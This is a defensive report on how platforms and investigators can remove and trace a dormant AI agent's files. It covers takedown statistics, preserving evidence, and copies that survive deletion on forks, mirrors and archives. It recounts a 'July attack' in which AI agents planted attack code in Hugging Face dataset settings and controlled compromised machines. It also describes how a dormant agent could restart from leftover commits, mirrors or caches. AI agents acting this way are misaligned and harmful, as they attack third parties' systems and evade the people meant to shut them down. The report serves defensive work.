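PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within 4 hours of being sent and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. PyPI's *Safety and Security Engineer Year in Review* (2024) also counted the time before malware was reported, and found that the total time it stayed online had fallen from days or months to hours or minutes.

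GitHub's clearest figures are for notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright holders ask a platform to remove copies of their work.

| Period | Notices | Repositories removed |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 964 | 6,358 |
| First half of 2024 | 1,041 | 18,472 |
| All of 2024 | More than 2,000 | 31,151 |
| All of 2025 | 2,661 | 47,228 |

The number of repositories removed depends heavily on a few large requests. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of the jump in early 2024 to a single takedown. August and November accounted for almost half of the removals in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, which suggests that the cause was bulk complaints about projects with many forks. The average notice in 2025 removed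 about 18 repositories.

This process reverses few removals. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2025) reports that people contested or retracted 41 notices in 2024, which kept 103 repositories online, about 0.3% of the number removed. The share of wrongful removals could be much higher, because owners who have abandoned a project or fear a lawsuit may never object.

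GitHub publishes less about the kinds of removal most relevant to this search. According to its *Appeals and other reinstatements*, GitHub's figures on reinstatement after abuse exclude spam, phishing and malware, so an outsider can't use them to calculate how often GitHub wrongly removes a repository as malware.

Copyright notices are also a poor tool against most dormant agents. A company could send one if its private code appeared in an agent's scaffold. GitHub received mass copyright notices after the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked in 2026. But it is legally unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and nobody is likely to claim ownership of an unknown agent's notes.

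### How quickly platforms acted in measured cases

| Case | Scale | Time until the platform acted |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, May 2026 | About 244,000 recorded downloads | By the day after HiddenLayer found it |
| Malicious LiteLLM release on PyPI, 2026 | Roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations | 2 hours 32 minutes after upload |

The fake OpenAI repository's count of 244,000 downloads is probably inflated. HiddenLayer found that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with 667 likes. Of those likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* suggests that the attackers also generated some of the downloads. The number of people who ran the malware is unknown, but it is likely to be far lower than the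 download count.

The quick removal also followed a longer period in which nobody noticed related files. HiddenLayer linked the repository to six others under a different account, which had been online since 24 April, 13 days before the discovery. A platform that measured only how quickly it responded to the report would not count those days.

LiteLLM is a software library for connecting programs to language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report LiteLLM Telnyx Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and administrators quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen users sent reports. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 40–50% of those installations fetch the newest version. The estimate in the table is based on these rates. Each extra minute before the quarantine would have added roughly 700 to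 850 installations.

Neither source reports a wrongful removal, but both cases involved obvious malware. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 shows how a fast response could hurt innocent people. The worm used compromised accounts to publish malicious npm packages and stole credentials to spread further (PyPI, 2025). It also created thousands of public repositories. Closing every account involved would have punished many of the worm's victims, who needed their files cleaned up, their credentials replaced and their accounts back.

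These times are a poor guide to how long a dormant agent would stay online, because a folder of notes might go unreported for years. But once somebody finds it, the platform usually has more time to decide carefully, because thousands of people aren't installing it every hour.

### What to do before deleting anything

A platform or an outside investigator can follow this order:

1. Save the files, their full history and their hashes, along with the account's profile, followers and recent activity. Record who made the copy and when. The platform should also save its private logs of logins, tokens and downloads.
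2. Cancel any working credentials. Investigators should report keys to their owners or to the companies that issued them, and should not test the keys by logging in.
3. Look for linked accounts by comparing hashes, scripts, followers and upload times. The platform can also compare network addresses.
4. Disable access to all the linked repositories at about the same time, after checking whether any belong to people whose accounts were stolen.
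5. Send the hashes and a short description to other platforms, preferably just before the removal.

The first two steps should happen together if a key is already public, since anyone could use it while the investigator is still copying files. If people are installing malware, the platform should quarantine the project at once.

Deleting a page before investigating it can destroy evidence of links between accounts. HiddenLayer found the six earlier repositories partly because some accounts that liked the fake OpenAI repository also followed the other account. That connection would have been much harder to make once the page and its list of likes were gone.

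Deletion can also hide which access keys still need cancelling. Without the original files, investigators can't tell whether a private set of weights was the only copy, or whether the folder contained a schedule for restarting the agent. Encrypted files are worth keeping too, since they may later find the decryption key on another machine.

Closing an account is more likely to destroy evidence than disabling one repository. PyPI's terms provide for immediately deleting a closed account's projects, although some information may remain in encrypted backups. PyPI also keeps activity logs for as long as it reasonably needs them. Hugging Face aims to delete the contents of a cancelled account within 90 days. Staff should therefore copy everything before they close an account, and keep the copy where only investigators can read it, because it may contain other people's private data.

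Early notice to other platforms matters because users often re-upload banned files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to copy models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models of real people. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Hugging Face could have checked uploads for exact copies if Civitai had sent it a list of hashes before the announcement.

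### Removing the files or watching who fetches them

A platform could delay removing a repository and record who downloads it. This might reveal the machine that is supposed to restart the agent, or a second agent that uses the repository as a dead drop. Only the platform can do this well, because it holds the access logs.

The platform learns something only when a person or program fetches the files, but the fetch also creates the danger, because whoever or whatever made it now has a copy. A long dormancy makes the choice harder. If, for illustration, the chance of a fetch is 1% a day, the platform has a 26% chance of seeing one within 30 days and a 60% chance within 90 days. Nobody knows how often a dormant agent's files would be fetched.

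| Approach | What the platform might learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete immediately | Only what its existing logs and saved copies contain | A helper elsewhere goes unnoticed |
| Leave the files available and watch | Who fetches them, and perhaps where the agent restarts | The agent restarts or spreads |
| Block downloads but log the requests | Who tries to fetch them | The failed request may prompt a switch to another copy |
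| Require a login | Which account fetches them | The account may be stolen, and the files still spread |

Blocking downloads while logging requests is usually the best compromise. The files can no longer be followed to their destination, but the logs can still reveal a helper that checks the repository on a schedule. GitHub already has a version of the last option, since it uses the login requirement as a temporary measure against widespread abuse of security-research files.

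The logs would still need careful reading, because search engines, security companies and researchers also download public files, and a request may come through a rented server whose user is hard to identify. A single request is therefore weak evidence of an attempted restart, but repeated requests at regular intervals from one machine are stronger evidence, particularly if they began before anyone reported the repository.

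Leaving the files fully available is hard to justify if they include malware, other people's working credentials or weights that exist nowhere else. One download of private weights could create a copy that nobody can take back. Leaving the files up to watch for activity is easier to justify when the repository holds only notes, the platform has arranged for the agent's known keys to be cancelled, and investigators have a specific reason to expect a helper. Even then, a named person should set an end date and have the authority to block access at any hour, because an agent that restarts may need only a few minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

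## Copies that survive deletion: forks, mirrors, caches and archives

When a platform deletes a repository, copies of its files may remain elsewhere, and sometimes on the platform itself. A dormant agent could restart from one of these copies. Investigators can also use them to study the deleted files.

| Kind of copy | What it keeps | When it copies | After the original disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
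| GitHub forks | All the Git data in a group of related repositories | At every upload, because the repositories share storage | Commits can stay accessible |
| GH Archive, an independent log of GitHub activity | Records of public events, without the files | Continuously, in hourly files | Keeps its records |
| Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code | Public code and its history | On repeated visits | Keeps the code, but accepts takedown requests |
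| Package mirrors | Package files | At regular intervals | Depends on the mirror |
| Hugging Face mirrors | Whatever the operator chooses | In advance, or when a user asks for a file | Depends on the mirror |
| Snapshots of hub metadata | Descriptions and settings | Often daily | Older snapshots may remain |
| Local caches and clones | Whatever the user downloaded | At download | Remain until the user deletes them |
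| Malware collections | Reported samples | When somebody submits one | Keep them on purpose |

### Commits that outlive a GitHub repository

GitHub keeps a repository and all its forks in one network that shares Git data. Anyone who knows a commit's hash can open that commit through another repository in the network. Deleting a fork removes its page and branches, but its commits can remain. If the owner deletes the original repository, GitHub puts an active fork at the head of the network, and the old commits stay accessible.

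In 2024, Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* drew attention to data that stays accessible after a fork is deleted. Truffle Security's researchers checked three popular repositories from a large AI company and found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks. People had apparently put a key in an example file while working and assumed that deleting the fork would remove it. TechTarget's *Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed forever* reports that GitHub confirmed the platform normally works this way.

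GitHub seems to have kept the design. *Forks*, in GitHub's documentation for companies that run it on their own servers, still warns that data from a deleted fork may be accessible through the rest of the fork network. If someone had saved an agent's notes in one of OpenClaw's many forks, deleting that fork might not have removed the notes.

According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, support staff can purge leftover commits only if the owner has first cleaned up the repository, no fork still refers to the data, and GitHub agrees that replacing the exposed credentials would not be enough. GitHub will not give the owner contact details for people with forks. It wrote this procedure for owners cleaning up their own mistakes, and an agent's notes may not count as sensitive data. An investigator would therefore need to ask GitHub whether it also purged the commits when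 it removed an abusive account.

### Activity records and source-code archives

GH Archive saves GitHub's public event feed, including the hashes of many commits that developers later tried to delete. It doesn't hold the files, but a searcher can use the hashes to find commits that GitHub still stores. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov used it to check such commits from 2020 onwards and found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project. Istio's team quickly revoked the token, so any remaining copies no longer worked.

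GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024) announced that GitHub would keep events for 30 days instead of 90 from 30 January 2025. The 90-day limit that Chidambaram and colleagues describe is therefore out of date, and a searcher now has 30 days to save an account's events.

In October 2025, GitHub also planned to drop commit summaries and counts from the feed's records of uploads (GitHub, 2025). GH Archive's newer records should contain less detail about each upload. Brizinov's method, which relied on the counts, would need changes to work on recent data. GitHub said it would keep the identifiers needed to look up the missing details, so an investigator can still collect them before a repository disappears.

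Software Heritage keeps the code itself. It can miss a repository that appears and disappears between its visits, so an empty result doesn't show that the repository never existed. It identifies files by a hash of their contents, so an investigator who has a file's hash can look for a copy without knowing which repository it came from.

### Malicious packages on PyPI mirrors

The best measurements of how long deleted files survive come from package mirrors. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) looked for 2,035 known malicious packages on 14 mirrors. The table shows seven of them.

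| Mirror | Malicious packages found | Share of the 2,035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 82% |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 80% |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 67% |
| Douban | 369 | 18% |
| Kakao | 224 | 11% |
| Huawei | 88 | 4% |
| Aliyun | 5 | 0.2% |

Mirrors copy new packages from PyPI at regular intervals, but some mirroring software may not copy deletions. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI sends mirrors no formal notice when it removes a malicious package. The large difference between Tsinghua and Aliyun suggests that operators can do much to keep deleted packages from remaining on their mirrors. One npm mirror blocked two of the fake font accounts after one day, before npm acted.

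A later study, *IntelliRadar*, reported more than 1,000 malicious packages on popular PyPI mirrors in 2024. One of these packages had over 600 downloads from mirrors. The two studies searched for different lists of packages, so comparing their totals can't show whether mirrors have become better or worse at removing malicious packages.

The 2023 study also found that about 40% of 861 malicious packages had their last recorded download more than two months after they were identified. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs, and some packages may have stayed available after they were identified, so the figure doesn't measure how many people installed a deleted package.

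If a scheduled job installs a dormant agent's scaffold as a package, an outdated mirror could let the job succeed even after PyPI has removed the package. The same job would fail on a computer that installs directly from PyPI.

The same delay helps researchers recover removed packages. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 5 npm mirrors, 12 PyPI mirrors and 6 RubyGems mirrors for packages that the registries had removed. From these and other sources, it obtained the files for 9,141 of 23,730 known malicious packages. It had only names and versions for the other 61%, so mirrors are an unreliable substitute for saving the evidence before removal.

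Code from a missing package may survive in another package. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, extracted only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code from 8,543 packages, because attackers often publish the same code in many packages. Research collections also preserve samples, and Guo and colleagues tested their detector on 809 malicious npm packages from one collection. VirusTotal may hold samples from Hugging Face too. These collections are much less likely to contain an agent's harmless notes, since people usually submit files they suspect of being malware.

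### Hugging Face mirrors and local copies

There seem to be no comparable measurements for mirrors of Hugging Face, such as HF-Mirror, which serves users in China. Whether a deleted file survives on a mirror depends on how the mirror works. If it only passes requests on to Hugging Face, the file becomes unavailable when the original does. If it stores files that users have requested, a popular model is more likely to survive than one nobody has downloaded. ModelScope is a separate hub, so any copy that a user uploaded there needs its own removal request.

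Platforms cannot control local copies. Hugging Face's software saves downloaded models in a cache folder so that users don't have to download them again, and a Git clone contains a repository's history as well as its current files. GitHub tells repository owners that they cannot remove data from other people's clones and can only ask those people to do it.

### How hub-stats preserved traces of the July attack

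Hugging Face's research-data page recommends that researchers start with community-maintained snapshots of the hub. *HF Data for Research*, an unofficial copy of that page, lists cfahlgren1/hub-stats, which has daily snapshots of information about models, datasets, Spaces and papers. hub-stats was a Hugging Face dataset with a commit history, so people could open an old snapshot after a newer one replaced it.

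The snapshots included the settings that uploaders write for their datasets. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents put attack code in those settings, and hub-stats automatically copied it. Removing the agents' datasets from Hugging Face did not remove these copies.

Kane, a research fellow who normally evaluates language models, describes the discovery in a LessWrong post. Kane had no particular experience in cybersecurity and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for public traces of the attack. After about a day, Codex had found several gigabytes of material, including the hub-stats snapshots. Kane had no special access to a model with relaxed cybersecurity restrictions, but had almost no trouble with refusals.

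The snapshots let outsiders check parts of the companies' accounts:

| What Kane found in hub-stats | What it added |
|---|---|
| Settings with the same unusual names as in Hugging Face's timeline | A link between the timeline and a particular account, newpc360 |
| An upload time of 11:30:52 on 11 July | Probably an earlier point in the attack than HiddenLayer's files cover |
| The address of OpenAI's package registry | Support for OpenAI's account of how the agents used it |
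| Scripts that repeatedly checked for commands | Details of how the agents controlled the compromised machines |

If the upload time is in UTC, the upload came about five and a half hours before the first one HiddenLayer recovered. Kane is 99% sure that the files were part of the attack, which is reasonable given the matching names and registry address. However, the snapshots covered only what the agents placed in public settings, not what they did inside Hugging Face's systems or on OpenAI's message board.

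The outside researchers who identified the "user-" accounts also used hub-stats. Its snapshots led them to the agents' output, which was still public in the official Hugging Face account. The output contained expired Hugging Face tokens, Amazon credentials and other keys. Hugging Face worked with the researchers to remove the exposed keys from public repositories.

The archive helped find files that the original clean-up missed. An attacker could have found the keys the same way, and deleting them from public pages would not have removed any copies that visitors had already made.

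Somebody had taken hub-stats down by 9 August, but Kane doesn't say who or why. Taking down the whole dataset removed the attack code from that source, along with a public record of millions of ordinary repositories. A better approach would be to give investigators a full copy, then republish the archive without the affected entries. This would take some work, because each old snapshot could contain the same entry.

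Kane was surprised that the companies had apparently not used an AI system to check their clean-up. The criticism is fair, since one person with a coding agent found the remaining copies in about a day. A hub should run the same kind of search after any serious removal, before announcing that the files are gone.

### Availability and evidence

| Surviving copy | How it could help a dormant agent | How it could help an investigator |
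|---|---|---|
| Leftover commits on GitHub | A helper that knows the hash could fetch notes or code | They show the files, with declared dates and authors |
| GH Archive | It has no files, but may contain the hashes of leftover commits | It records an account's activity after the account has gone |
| Package mirrors | They may still supply a removed scaffold | Researchers can recover the package |
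| Metadata snapshots | They may contain instructions that someone put in a description | They show which account published what, and when |
| Local caches | A helper could restart the agent without contacting the platform | An examination of the computer may show when the files arrived |

The best compromise is to preserve the evidence in a private store and take down public copies that could help restart the agent. The store needs access controls and a log of who opens the files, because a thief could also use the evidence to restart the agent.

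### Small notes and large weights

Text is much more likely than model weights to survive by accident. An agent's 50 kilobytes of notes will fit in a code archive, a package mirror or even a metadata snapshot. A 35-gigabyte model is 700,000 times larger, and few archives have a reason to pay to store it.

The difference also affects mirrors of entire sites. A university can host a full copy of PyPI, but Hugging Face's language models alone take up about a thousand times as much space.

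Archives may not keep a model's weights. A Git copy of a large model often contains only a pointer file, which is enough to recognise an exact copy of the weights elsewhere but not to run the agent.

Copies of popular open models are likely to survive deletion, since many users have them in local caches and converted versions are common. An agent's private weights may not have been copied if they had no downloads, so removing them early could be permanent, provided the uploader did not keep the original. A download count of zero suggests that no one copied the weights but doesn't prove it, so Hugging Face's staff should check the access logs and look for other repositories that share the same chunks.

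### Confirming a removal

The investigator should start the list of identifiers before the platform deletes anything. It should include each file's SHA-256 hash and its Git hash, which Git calculates differently, as well as commit hashes, account and repository names, and the name and version of any package. For notes and prompts, a few distinctive phrases can also help find copies that someone has edited.

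| Where to check | What to look up or ask | What this can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original platform | File hashes and names. Ask staff to check private repositories and backups | Whether known files are still available | Whether altered copies exist |
| GitHub's fork network | Every recorded commit hash. Ask GitHub about purging | Whether those commits still open | Whether unrecorded commits remain |
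| Package mirrors | Package names and versions | Whether each mirror still supplies them | What unlisted or private mirrors hold |
| Other hubs and Hugging Face mirrors | Repository names and file hashes | Whether an exact public copy remains there | Whether someone has a private copy |
| Software Heritage and VirusTotal | File hashes | Whether they list the known files | Who has already downloaded them |
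| GH Archive and metadata snapshots | Account and repository names, plus distinctive phrases | Which records and text remain public | Who has saved an older version |
| Downloaders | Ask the platform which accounts and network addresses fetched the files | Some of the places a copy went | Whether the recipients kept it or passed it on |

Leon's *TruffleHog now finds all Deleted & Private Commits on GitHub* introduced a free tool that can find the hashes of leftover GitHub commits when the investigator did not record them. The tool is slow because it has to test thousands of possible hashes within GitHub's request limits, so it is better suited to searching one suspicious network than the whole site.

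The investigator should repeat these checks a few weeks later. GitHub warns that a colleague with an old clone can put deleted data back with one ordinary upload, and an outdated mirror may remove the files only after its operator receives a request. A report that the files are gone should list the place and date of each check and state that nobody can verify that private copies were deleted.
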